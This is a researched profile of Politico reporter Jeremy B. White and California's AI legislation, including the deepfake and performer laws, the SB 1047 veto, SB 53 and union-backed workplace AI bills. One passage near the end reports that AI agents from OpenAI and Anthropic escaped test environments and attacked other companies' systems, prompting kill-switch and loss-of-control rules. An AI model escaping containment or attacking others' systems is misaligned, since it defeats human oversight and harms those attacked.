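# Jeremy B. White: California politics reporter at Politico

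## Who is Jeremy B. White, and what has he covered?

Jeremy B. White has covered California politics since 2018 for Politico, a news organisation focused on government and elections. Before that, he reported on the state legislature for the Sacramento Bee, the daily newspaper of California's capital. He co-wrote California Playbook, Politico's newsletter on the state's politics, for about five years. In 2023 he moved to a reporting job mainly covering the legislature, organised labour and ballot initiatives, which are proposed laws that go to a public vote if supporters gather enough signatures. He has no known public position on the risks of AI.

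His beat matters to AI policy mostly because of where AI companies are based. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and Google, Meta and Nvidia are a short drive south. Congress has passed no general law on the safety of AI models, which leaves Sacramento considerable room to regulate them. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required safety measures from developers of the most expensive models. It would have affected nearly every leading AI company, according to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024), since those companies either are in Silicon Valley or do business with California, the world's fifth-largest economy. Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The people who fought over the bill included legislators, lobbyists, union officials and the governor's staff, the kinds of people a statehouse reporter deals with every working day.

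### How a California bill becomes law

California has a Senate of 40 members and an Assembly of 80, and both must pass a bill in the same form before the governor can sign it. Only a legislator can introduce a bill, but the idea, and often the first draft, comes from a union, trade association, company or advocacy group, which people in Sacramento call the bill's sponsor. A committee normally can't hear a bill until 30 days after it is printed. The house's rules committee sends it to one or more policy committees that handle its subject. If the bill would cost the state money, it also goes to the appropriations committee. Then the full house votes. Most bills need a majority of all the members, 21 in the Senate or 41 in the Assembly, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote. The bill then goes through the same process in the second house, and if that house changes the text, the first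 house must vote on the changes. The governor can sign the bill, veto it with a message giving the reasons, or do nothing and let it become law. Two-thirds of each house can override a veto, but legislators almost never do.

A bill can spend months in the early stages without a vote. In 2014 Assemblyman Adrin Nazarian introduced one on insurance for ride-hailing companies, and the California Legislature's *Complete Bill History* (2014) lists its small procedural steps. The bill came back from the printer on February 21. On March 28 it went to the Utilities and Commerce Committee and the Insurance Committee, and took on Nazarian's amendments the same day. Nazarian cancelled the first hearing, set for April 21, and a week later the committee postponed the next one. The history doesn't give the reasons for these steps, and much of a Capitol reporter's work is finding out who asked for the delay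 and what they wanted in return.

The largest public fight of White's years at the Bee was over SB 277, a 2015 bill by Democratic senators Richard Pan and Ben Allen that ended the "personal belief" exemption, which let parents send unvaccinated children to school. A measles outbreak at Disneyland that sickened more than 100 people had prompted the bill. When it cleared the Senate Education Committee that April, over objections that it violated religious freedom, Richardson noted in *Mandatory Vaccinations vs. Personal Choice* that Pan was a former pediatrician.

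The bill was due to go next to the appropriations committee, where bills can be quietly held back for good. The two senators avoided this by cutting a provision that would have made schools tell parents their immunisation rates. California Healthline's *Amended Vaccine Bill Bypasses Appropriations Committee Vote*, relying on the Bee's politics blog, Capitol Alert, explained that the change left no costs for the committee to review. The Senate passed SB 277 by 25 votes to 10 in May, KFF Health News reported, and the Assembly passed it by 46 to 30 in June. The Senate approved the Assembly's version on June 29. Opponents promised a round-the-clock vigil to win a veto from the governor, Jerry Brown, according to KFF Health News' *California Senate OKs Mandatory Vaccine Bill*, but Brown signed the bill on June 30.

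A governor can influence a bill before it reaches his desk. In 2019 Pan returned with SB 276, which tightened the medical exemptions that SB 277 had left in place. Newsom, by then governor, made no comment while the bill went through the Senate. Nine days after the Senate approved it, a reporter asked him about it as he left the stage at a Democratic convention, and he voiced doubts (Los Angeles Times, 2019). He won changes to the bill and signed it that September. When a governor voices doubts while the second house still has a bill, he can move votes or force amendments, and he can also show lobbyists that they might win a veto.

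Lobbyists press at every one of these points, both in private and in public. When California was trying to regulate ride-hailing, then a new technology, the companies' campaign included hundreds of drivers in T-shirts at public hearings and rallies on the Capitol grounds, according to an interviewee in Insurance Journal's *Uber Deploys Lobbyists to Reshape Driver Rules in California* (2015). Lyft had spent $362,000 on lobbying the legislature since 2013. Some of the changes the companies wanted were quite minor, such as a bill that would have spared drivers from buying commercial licence plates, at an extra $8 to $80 a year. Unions have their own lobbyists, and they can also offer campaign money and members who will knock on doors at election time. They sponsor bills and endorse other people's, and some of them backed SB 1047.

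### At the Sacramento Bee, 2014–2016

White started at the Bee in January 2014. On his last day, December 9, 2016, the Sacramento public radio station CapRadio (2016) interviewed him about the opening of the new legislative session and his favourite moments on the beat. CapRadio described him as the paper's state politics reporter and said he was leaving to become a foreign correspondent in Phnom Penh, Cambodia. He was therefore at the paper for the whole 2015–16 session, including the vaccine bill and much of the first fight over ride-hailing.

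His signed articles from those years are hard to trace through other outlets, which generally credited the Bee or Capitol Alert rather than the reporter when they picup the paper's stories. The passages they quoted still give an idea of how the paper covered the Capitol. In July 2015, state Sen. Mark Leno brought a bill to regulate e-cigarettes before the Assembly's Governmental Organization Committee, which handles tobacco, alcohol and gambling. No tobacco company testified against it, and the official analyses listed none in opposition. The Bee checked the lobbying disclosure forms and found that two tobacco companies, Altria and RAI (Reynolds American), had lobbied on the bill. Voice of San Diego, a local news site, used that finding to explain the committee's position: a majority wanted to defeat the bill but did not want to side openly with the tobacco industry.

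During the vaccine fight, opponents of SB 277 alleged that drug company money was driving the bill. Legislators had taken money from the industry, including $90,250 to the Assembly speaker, Toni Atkins, the second-largest amount. Capitol Alert did the same kind of check here, going through lobbying and legislative committee reports for the first quarter of 2015, and found no link between the industry and the bill, California Healthline reported. The drugmakers' trade association also denied working for the bill behind the scenes. One quarter's filings can't settle whether the allegation was true, but they are better evidence than the size of a donation. White may have worked on either story, or on neither.

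Christopher Cadelago, a colleague of White's at the Bee, covered Brown and Kamala Harris for the paper over roughly the same years and left in early 2018 for Politico's White House team, according to Seven Letter (2018), a communications firm. By 2023 he was running Politico's California bureau, with White on his staff.

How White moved from one employer to the other is less clear. The notices that give dates for his career skip the time between December 2016 and 2018, so it is uncertain how long he stayed in Cambodia and which publications he wrote for.

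### At Politico, from 2018

White had been part of Politico's California team since 2018, Ahmed (2022) reported in *Korte joins Politico to co-author California Playbook* for Talking Biz News, a business journalism site. Politico launched the California Playbook newsletter in 2015 as its first venture into the state. David Siders and Carla Marinucci were still writing it in February 2018, so White must have become a co-author later. Lara Korte, who also came from the Bee, joined him as co-author in March 2022.

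A newsletter like this goes out in the morning to people who work in politics or want something from those who do. Unlike reporters on a newspaper beat, its writers have to keep up with everything at once, including the budget, the next election, hiring, and bills in trouble. White therefore covered a broad range of subjects at Politico, and several had more to do with campaigns than with legislation.

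One early example is the race for California's 25th congressional district, north of Los Angeles, which White discussed on *Press Play*, a programme on the Los Angeles public radio station KCRW. The station's guest page, *Jeremy B. White*, lists the interview. Katie Hill, a Democrat who had taken the seat from a Republican in 2018, resigned the following year, and candidates from across the political spectrum ran to replace her. The Republican Mike Garcia won the seat in May 2020. Such races draw national attention because a few closely divided districts can decide which party controls the House.

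In 2021, Governor Gavin Newsom faced a recall, an election in which California voters can remove an official before the term ends. His opponents, many of them angry about his pandemic restrictions, had collected enough signatures to force the vote. Voters decided whether to remove Newsom and, separately, who would replace him if he lost. The replacement needed only to finish ahead of the other candidates, so Newsom could have lost with 49 percent support and been replaced by someone with far less. That September, about 62 percent voted to keep him.

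The fight over who would lead the Assembly was largely among Democrats. The speaker appoints committee chairs and members, and so can do a lot to help or block a bill. Anthony Rendon had been speaker since March 2016. In May 2022 a fellow Democrat, Robert Rivas, announced that he had the votes to succeed him, but Rendon declined to step aside. The two camps competed for Democratic members' support for months before agreeing on a handover date, and Rivas became speaker on June 30, 2023. Because Democrats hold a large majority, their internal disputes often affect legislation more than anything Republicans do. Knowing which members had backed each man therefore helped a reporter cover the bills that followed.

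A memo to Politico's staff, reprinted in Talking Biz News' *Politico adds three to expand California politics coverage*, mentions both the recall and the speakership fight. The memo is undated, but its references to White's five years on the newsletter and a new hire's July 5 start date suggest mid-2023. White's editors, including Cadelago, used it to announce that he would become a senior reporter on "the intersection of politics and policy in the California legislature", and that his beat would include organised labour and ballot initiatives. They called him "one of POLITICO's most versatile reporters" and a household name among Playbook's readers. Editors write such memos to please the person concerned, so the praise is weak evidence. The list of subjects is more useful because it comes from the people who assigned and edited his work.

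A reporter covering California's legislature also needs to follow labour and ballot initiatives, because the same disputes often involve all three. In 2019 unions won a law, AB 5, that pushed companies to treat many more of their workers as employees. Uber, Lyft and other app companies could not get the exemption they wanted from the legislature, so they spent about $200 million on an initiative, Proposition 22, and won the exemption when voters passed it in November 2020. The threat of an initiative can be enough to make the legislature act. In 2018 a property developer, Alastair Mactaggart, had a consumer privacy measure ready for the ballot, and legislators hurriedly passed a privacy law so that he would withdraw it. Technology companies disliked the law but preferred it to the initiative, because the legislature can amend its own statutes far more easily than those passed by voters.

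White continued to cover elections after he changed roles. In 2024 Katie Porter, a Democrat from Orange County, gave up her House seat to run for the US Senate. In California, all candidates for a congressional seat run in a single primary, and the top two advance to the November election regardless of party, so Democrats who want the same seat have a strong reason to attack each other early. Two Democrats running for Porter's seat, Dave Min and Joanna Weiss, attacked each other in a series of harsh advertisements, and White discussed on KCRW whether the damage could help a Republican win the district. Min advanced from the primary and kept the seat Democratic that November.

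KCRW's guest page calls him a senior politics and policy reporter and a former co-author of Playbook, which is consistent with the 2023 memo. The page is undated, and no later notice confirms that he still held the post in 2026. The latest of the three interviews it lists, from September 2024, was about AI bills that Newsom had just signed, on election deepfakes and the protection of Hollywood performers.

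## How did AI enter his coverage of California politics?

White started covering AI through his existing beats. By 2024 he was covering the legislature and organised labour, and people on those beats were behind much of that year's AI legislation. An actors' union wanted limits on digital copies of its members, and legislators wanted to keep fake videos out of the election campaign. The bills then went to Newsom, who had until the end of September to sign or veto them. On September 6 White discussed SB 1047 on POLITICO Tech, Politico's technology podcast. According to the show notes for *Newsom’s AI dilemma* (2024), he was there to explain who had the most influence on the governor's decisions.

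### The KCRW interview

Fortune (2024) reported that Newsom signed five AI bills on September 17. Three dealt with elections and two with performers. KCRW invited White onto *Press Play* that week to explain them. Ta's *New CA laws target deepfakes. Opponents say this violates free speech* is the fullest account of what he said, but it paraphrases much of the conversation, so some of the wording is Ta's.

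White said one election law let courts order people to take down misleading, manipulated content they had posted. He said a post would be legal if it carried a disclaimer that it was distorted or satirical. One of the two laws for performers tightened rules on the use of digital likenesses, and the other gave families more say over artificial versions of dead relatives.

He also reported that people in the technology industry had free speech concerns under the First Amendment. He expected lawsuits and thought the laws would be "in limbo for a little while". He thought it would be very complicated to draw the line between satire and other content, and doubted there would be a clear answer before people voted that November. Ta's quotations from him don't show whether he thought the laws were wise or constitutional.

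White came closest to a judgement of his own when the conversation turned to whether the laws would have happened without the 2023 Hollywood strikes. He did not answer directly, but pointed to the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, and to the Teamsters, who represent truck drivers and were worried about autonomous vehicles. He said union activism over technology had "absolutely been a major part of the politics in Sacramento". His comment assessed the unions' influence but left open whether they were right.

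Ta's article contains one clear error. It says White noted that Newsom also signed SB 1047 that Tuesday, but Newsom had not yet decided on the bill. He vetoed it on September 29, as Nguyễn reported in *Newsom Vetoes Bill to Create First-in-Nation AI Safety Measures*. White had discussed the pending decision on the podcast less than two weeks earlier, so the mistake probably arose in the write-up, although he may have misspoken on air.

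### Consent for digital replicas

A digital replica is a computer-generated version of a performer's voice or appearance that is realistic enough to pass for the real person. Ables and De Vynck (2024) noted in the Washington Post that concern about Hollywood's use of AI was a prominent part of the 2023 actors' strike. Actors feared that a studio could scan them once, pay them for a day and use the scan indefinitely. The contract that ended the strike after 118 days required consent and payment for replicas, but it bound only the companies that signed it.

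AB 2602 put a version of that protection into state law. It voids a contract clause that lets a replica do work the performer would otherwise have done in person, but only if the clause lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union negotiating over it. A performer with a lawyer can still sign away broad rights, so the law mainly helps people who sign without advice.

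AB 1836 covers dead performers. California already gave heirs control over commercial use of a celebrity's likeness for 70 years after death, but with wide exceptions for films and other creative works. Under AB 1836, anyone who puts a replica of a dead performer into a film, programme or recording without the estate's consent owes at least $10,000. News, documentary and satire remain exempt, within limits.

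Neither performer law was challenged in the lawsuits that soon followed over the election laws. In September 2026, Newsom signed further changes to the civil and criminal law on likeness and impersonation, according to *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

### The election laws in court

The quarrel that made the election bills famous began on July 26, 2024, when Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr Reagan", published a mock campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris. In it, an AI-generated imitation of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls had labelled the video as parody. Elon Musk then shared it on X, which he owns, and Newsom vowed to outlaw such material. He signed the bills within weeks, according to a CalMatters commentary (2025). But a version of AB 2655 dates from February 14, 2024, months before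 the video, according to the bill history cited in Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees* (2026), a court filing by the law's opponents.

AB 2839 applied to people who made and spread deceptive audio and video that had been deliberately created or altered so that a reasonable person would think it was authentic. In the months before an election, the law banned this content if it showed a candidate doing or saying something that never happened and was "reasonably likely" to harm the candidate's reputation or chances. It also covered fakes about election officials and voting equipment that could undermine confidence in a result. Anyone who received the material could sue.

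White's summary of the disclaimer rule, at least as Ta paraphrased it, overstated the protection a disclaimer gave. Disclaimers protected satire, broadcasters, and candidates who posted altered material of themselves, but other people could not make a deceptive deepfake of a candidate legal by labelling it.

AB 2655 required large online platforms to give Californians a way to report deceptive election content, to remove the worst of it within 72 hours of a report, and to label other material as manipulated. Candidates and officials could go to court if a platform failed to act.

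White expected legal challenges, and the first had already begun. Kohls's lawyers say in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) that they sued minutes after Newsom signed the bills. They argued that the term "materially deceptive" was so vague that officials could choose which jokes to punish, and that commentators who made their living from an online audience would censor themselves. AB 2839 exempted labelled satire, but the required label was too large to fit on Kohls's videos. The satirical site The Babylon Bee, the video platform Rumble and Musk's X Corp. filed their own suits. The platforms mainly objected that AB 2655 made them police their users' political speech and gave them an incentive to delete too much.

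California's lawyers replied that AB 2839 applied only to content that seemed real, and that it resembled long-accepted laws against defamation and fraud. They pointed to the robocalls before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged people not to vote. Their expert argued that deepfakes are hard to forget and spread too fast for the government to correct them.

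Judge John Mendez temporarily blocked AB 2839 on October 2, 2024, before the election and sooner than White had thought likely. He gave his final ruling in August 2025, in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025). Mendez accepted that deepfakes endanger elections and that the state has a compelling interest in dealing with them. But he found that AB 2839 did not use the least restrictive means available, as a law that restricts political speech by its content must. The law punished only deepfakes that hurt a candidate, not those that helped one, which Mendez treated as viewpoint discrimination. It also let almost anyone sue, even if the content had not harmed them.

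Mendez suggested narrower laws that might survive. For instance, California could ban falsehoods about the time, place or manner of voting, or allow only candidates harmed by a fake to sue over it. Defamation law already gave victims some recourse, and fact-checking could help counter fakes. He was not persuaded that these methods would fail, and the state's evidence that they would does look thin for such a broad law. The state's argument about speed is harder to dismiss, since a correction that arrives after election day is of little use to the candidate.

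Satire proved as difficult as White had predicted. The state had said earlier in the case that a voter might take the Harris video for real. At the final hearing, Mendez asked the state's lawyer whether the law covered the video, and she would not take a position. Mendez took this as a sign that the law was too vague for people to know how to obey it. He also rejected the compulsory label, which he said "would kill the joke". He found all of AB 2839 unconstitutional, but his order protects only Kohls, The Babylon Bee and a third plaintiff, Kelly Chang Rickert, from enforcement.

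Mendez blocked AB 2655 on different grounds. He ruled from the bench on August 5, 2025 that it conflicted with Section 230, a 1996 federal law that generally shields online platforms from liability for what their users post and overrides conflicting state laws. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) barred enforcement against X and Rumble and left their free-speech claims undecided. California then agreed not to enforce the law against any other platform, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. Under the same court's *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025), that agreement ends if a higher court throws out the judgment.

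The state appealed in September 2025 and asked the federal appeals court in January 2026 to revive AB 2655, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. X and the other challengers filed their replies in March, eighteen months into what White had called a "little while."

### Unions and AI bills, 2024–2026

The Teamsters, White's other example of union activism, did worse than the actors. When White spoke to KCRW, a bill to require a trained person aboard heavy driverless trucks was awaiting Newsom's decision. Newsom vetoed it later that month, as he had a similar one in 2023. Another attempt to protect truckers failed in 2025, according to San Jose Inside's *Union Leaders Tell Newsom to Regulate AI*.

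It is unclear how much White covered of the later fighting, which centred on AI in the workplace, because other outlets' accounts do not credit stories to him. In 2025 state Sen. Jerry McNerney carried SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have stopped companies from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire people. It would also have banned using such systems to punish workers for organising a union or to infer their religion. Newsom vetoed it on October 13, Bloomberg Government reported in *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). He wrote that he shared McNerney's concern but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even "the most innocuous tools", according to HR Dive.

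In February 2026, labour leaders from Nevada and other states that vote early in the Democratic presidential primaries joined a union campaign for AI limits in California. They told Newsom he would need to be tougher on the technology industry if he wanted their support in 2028, according to Bloomberg Law's *Unions From Early Primary States Heap Pressure on Newsom Over AI* (2026). He also faced pressure not to hurt the industry. Julie Salley, a consultant to the Assembly's privacy committee, told students that month that doing so would hurt the state, and that she would not want to be the governor who caused a recession before running for federal office.

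Newsom acted first by executive order. In May, he told state agencies to look for ways to soften job losses from AI, such as severance policies and subsidised employment, and to review how unions were bargaining over the technology, according to CalMatters' *After AI layoffs, Newsom orders state government to find ways to ease the pain* (2026).

The bills reached Newsom that autumn. By the end of September 30, his last day to act, unions had won seven of the nine they had asked him to sign, Johnson (2026) reported in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*. An earlier version of the story, which Lost Coast Outpost published before the count was final, was headlined *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026).

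McNerney's new bill, SB 947, replaced the one Newsom had vetoed. Under the bill, an employer may not fire or discipline someone based solely on an AI system. If the system was the main evaluator, a person must review and corroborate the decision, and workers can ask to see the data behind it, according to a news report reprinted by the California State Senate, *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours*. To advance, the bill had to drop an appeals process, its coverage of contractors, and workers' right to sue to make an employer comply. "It should be a stronger bill," Lorena Gonzalez, the president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, told CalMatters.

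Among the other new laws, the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) lists one that requires employers to give more information about layoffs caused by AI, another that bans tools for predicting workers' emotions or collecting data from their brains, and a third that bans AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms. The nurses' union won a requirement that licensed professionals, rather than AI, make clinical decisions. A law sponsored by the Communications Workers of America gives customers the right to reach a human representative within 15 minutes of asking for one.

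Both vetoed bills concerned health care. One would have prohibited replacing mental health workers with AI, and the other would have protected staff from retaliation if they refused to follow an AI recommendation.

Newsom signed most of what the unions had asked for, but their threat over 2028 may not be the reason. SB 947 was weaker by the time it reached him, and public worry about AI and jobs gave him reasons of his own to sign. The unions had also not yet backed him in return. A spokesman for the AFL-CIO, the national federation that decides on presidential endorsements, told Johnson it was too soon to discuss one.

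## What did he report about the defeat of SB 1047, and does the explanation hold?

Soon after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, White and Lara Korte, his former Playbook co-author, wrote a Politico article headlined "How California politics killed a nationally important AI bill". They stressed the power of the bill's opponents, while Newsom said he vetoed it because it was badly designed. Both could be true, and weighing them requires some knowledge of what the bill would have done.

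### What the bill required

State Sen. Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and cost more than $100 million. Kohler and Klaus (2024) wrote in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* that the bill targeted models just beyond the flagship models of the day, such as GPT-4. The bill also applied to a company that spent $10 million or more modifying another developer's covered model, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

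The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm". *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, describes this as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Examples in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, include cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and the development of chemical, nuclear or biological weapons.

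The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have required developers, before training a covered model, to write a safety plan and build in a way to shut the model down. According to a later California State Assembly committee summary, they would also have had to assess the risks before release and add reasonable safeguards, subject to outside audits. The bill would have barred release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, and let the attorney general read the full safety plan. It would also have protected whistleblowers and set up CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. Another Assembly analysis, of an earlier version, describes a requirement that operators of large computing clusters check who their customers were.

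Wiener weakened the bill on August 15, partly in response to industry advice. *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill* (Bustamante, 2024) reported that he dropped the penalty for perjury and a proposed state office called the Frontier Model Division. The bill kept a separate Board of Frontier Models. KQED's *California Blinks* reported that he also removed the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe, although the state could still act against an imminent threat. The amended bill required developers to take "reasonable care", a standard that courts already apply in negligence cases. Kohler and Klaus thought it mostly clarified a duty that AI companies already had. Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of the industry, told KQED that the bill had been "watered down" and was mainly symbolic.

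The Senate had passed the original version 32 to 1 in May. The Assembly passed the amended version 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate then approved the changes 30 to 9. So opposition in the Senate grew even as the bill became milder. Newsom vetoed it on September 29. An override would have needed 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had received.

### The article by White and Korte

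White and Korte wrote that the bill's demise "underscored the powerful forces arrayed against regulation that's seen as going too far". The Center for AI Policy quoted this line, the article's thesis, three days after the veto in *Politico: Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley Quash AI Safety Effort* (2024).

In the article, White and Korte quoted Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy, which had backed the bill. He told them that the bill "would have spurred Congress to act" and could have bought time. They noted his group's ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. We can't infer what White or Korte thought of the bill from their reporting of his regret over the veto.

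The thesis is more cautious than the headline, because a bill can face powerful opponents and still fail for another reason, while "killed" means that politics was the cause. Editors usually write headlines, so the thesis is probably the better guide to what the two reporters meant. Their phrase "seen as going too far" also leaves open whether the bill did go too far.

### Evidence of political pressure

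There is little doubt that the opponents were powerful. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. Fortune (2024) reported OpenAI's warning that businesses might leave the state. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills*, Meta and Google together spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying in the first half of the year, but that money also covered dozens of other policies.

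The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the campaign against the bill, according to Transformer's opinion piece *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*. After the veto, the firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen thanked Newsom for choosing economic growth over "safetyism, doomerism, and decline".

Newsom also faced opposition from prominent Democrats. On August 15, the day Wiener amended the bill, eight Democratic members of the US House from California, led by Zoe Lofgren, wrote to him against it. They argued that methods for measuring AI risks were still at an early stage, and that the bill concentrated on extreme scenarios and neglected harms already happening, such as misinformation and non-consensual deepfakes. According to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*, they wrote that it would create "unnecessary risks for California's economy with very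 little public safety benefit". Given the date, they were probably criticising the earlier text, but Lofgren still objected to the final version. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, also urged a veto. This opposition made it easier for Newsom to reject a bill that his party's legislators had passed.

Newsom spoke openly about his concern for the industry. "I want to maintain our dominance," he told a Salesforce conference in mid-September, although he added that he felt responsible for addressing the more extreme risks. He had watched two AI leaders argue backstage over whether he should sign. Days before the veto, he told the Los Angeles Times that the decision on a bill like this depended on "who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they were. He may have been half joking, but this is the most direct evidence that lobbying could have changed the outcome.

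Newsom's ties to the technology industry went back decades. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to his campaign against the 2021 recall. Donations that large can help donors get a hearing, but they don't show that he vetoed the bill in return.

Wiener said that the governor's office had not engaged with his own office while the bill was going through the legislature. If Newsom objected mainly to the bill's design, he missed a chance to change it, because Wiener was rewriting the bill that summer and might have met some of the objections. By contrast, when Newsom vetoed the driverless truck bill that same weekend, he said he had offered amendments. Wiener had his own reasons to complain, but his account fits the view that Newsom had no strong wish to rescue SB 1047.

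The public, however, seems to have supported the bill. In an August poll, at least 80 percent of California voters supported its core provisions, according to an opinion piece in The Guardian. Groups sympathetic to the bill had commissioned or run the polls, and its opponents called them biased. But a sympathetic pollster worked with an opponent on a September poll that tested the arguments against the bill, and 62 percent were still in favour.

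CSET, a technology policy research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that observers saw lobbying and congressional opposition as key factors in Newsom's decision. That supports White and Korte's account, although some of those observers may have relied on the same press coverage.

### Newsom's objections to the bill

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models based on their cost and computing power, regardless of how people used them. A large model that only summarised emails would face the same rules as one that helped run a power grid, while a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous but escape the rules. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security". He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and accepted that the state might need to act alone, but he wanted rules based on evidence.

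The argument about use is weaker for the harms this bill addressed. If a general-purpose model can help someone make a biological weapon, the danger comes from what it can do, even if the company sells it as an email assistant. Size is a crude measure of that ability, but using it lets developers know before training starts whether the rules will apply. The point about small models is a better argument for covering them too than for leaving every model uncovered. Wiener complained that Newsom was criticising the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

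Some opponents had reasons unrelated to protecting the largest companies. Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, supports AI regulation but feared that SB 1047 would harm open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. Its president, Mark Surman, told Roll Call that a developer could run all the proper safety tests and still be liable if someone else altered the model and caused harm. The bill's supporters replied that the amendments had largely dealt with this. Kohler and Klaus noted, for example, that the shutdown duty applied only to models within the developer's control. Meta had a commercial interest in the same objection because its Llama models were open to download and modification. The objection helps explain why the opposition was so broad, but Newsom did not mention open source in his veto message.

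Newsom's record that year also counts against the idea that he simply did what the industry wanted. He signed 17 other AI bills, including the deepfake and performer laws that White discussed on KCRW. He also signed limits on "addictive feeds" for children over the objections of two technology trade groups. But most of the AI laws covered particular uses, and none put duties like SB 1047's on the companies training the largest models. White and Korte's thesis was about regulation seen as going too far, so it is consistent with his signing narrower bills.

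Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, gave KQED an explanation that combines the two accounts. He said few people in Sacramento had the technical knowledge to predict the bill's effects, and with so many people in the industry calling it dangerous, a veto may have seemed the safer choice. This explanation seems the most likely. It would mean that Newsom's doubts were sincere and that the lobbying did much to create them. The thesis of White and Korte's article therefore holds up well. The headline's claim that politics killed the bill is plausible, but there is no good evidence that Newsom would have signed it if the companies had not opposed it.

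### SB 53, the narrower law

On the day of the veto, Governor Gavin Newsom announced that outside experts would help the state develop rules for AI. They included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. Their report came out in June 2025, and Wiener drew on it for a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed that bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

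SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. StateScoop reported that developers of frontier models must publish their safety frameworks, report major incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. The attorney general can seek civil penalties from companies that don't comply, according to the Governor of California (2025). The main duties apply to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. According to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, the law defines a catastrophic risk roughly as one that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

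The law requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. It doesn't set a level of safety that models must meet.

White's Politico colleague Chase DiFeliciantonio wrote about the negotiations in *How California struck a landmark law to rein in rogue AI* (2025). According to an AI-generated summary of the piece, large companies and venture capital firms successfully lobbied to remove the bill's third-party audits and raise its revenue threshold. Anthropic supported the final version.

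Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 fits both explanations of his veto of SB 1047, that he doubted the bill's design and that he wanted to avoid a fight with the technology industry. He had asked for rules based on expert advice, and a year later he signed a bill that drew on it. But SB 53 lacked the parts of SB 1047 that would have constrained companies most, including the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

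Newsom's stated reason for vetoing SB 1047 in 2024 is less convincing because he signed SB 53 in 2025. SB 53 also selects companies by size, using computing power and revenue, and it takes no more account than SB 1047 did of how people use a model. His best defence is that he had objected to "stringent standards" for every large model, and a crude threshold does less damage when the main duty is to publish information. That distinction is reasonable, but it suggests that the burden on companies mattered more to him than the choice of threshold.

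Weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom vetoed a bill to make companion chatbots safer for young people. Technology groups had run social media ads urging the public to ask for a veto, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State rejects AI safety laws as firms threaten exit* (2025). Newsom again gave a policy reason for a decision the industry wanted, saying the state could not prepare children for a future with AI by keeping them from using it.

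### Newsom's 2026 proposals and the new legislature

In 2026 Newsom took up some of the ideas he had rejected. AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from test environments and attacked other companies' systems, and some industry leaders were calling for slower development. In early September he signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations to assess the safety of AI models, and AB 1405, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026) describes both laws.

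On September 18 he ordered state agencies to put them into effect faster. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) also gave officials until November 16 to recommend further changes to the law. They were to consider placing independent inspectors inside AI companies, verifying the safety reports those companies file, requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, and adding loss of control of an AI to the incidents companies must report.

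Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, pointed out that some of these measures, including the kill switch, had been in the bill Newsom vetoed. Newsom did not specifically object to a shutdown requirement in his 2024 veto message.

The recommendations came out on November 18 and went further than SB 1047 in several ways. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified plans for containing a dangerous model. In an emergency the state could order an immediate shutdown, whereas SB 1047 would have required developers to build the means to shut a model down. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement,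 in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

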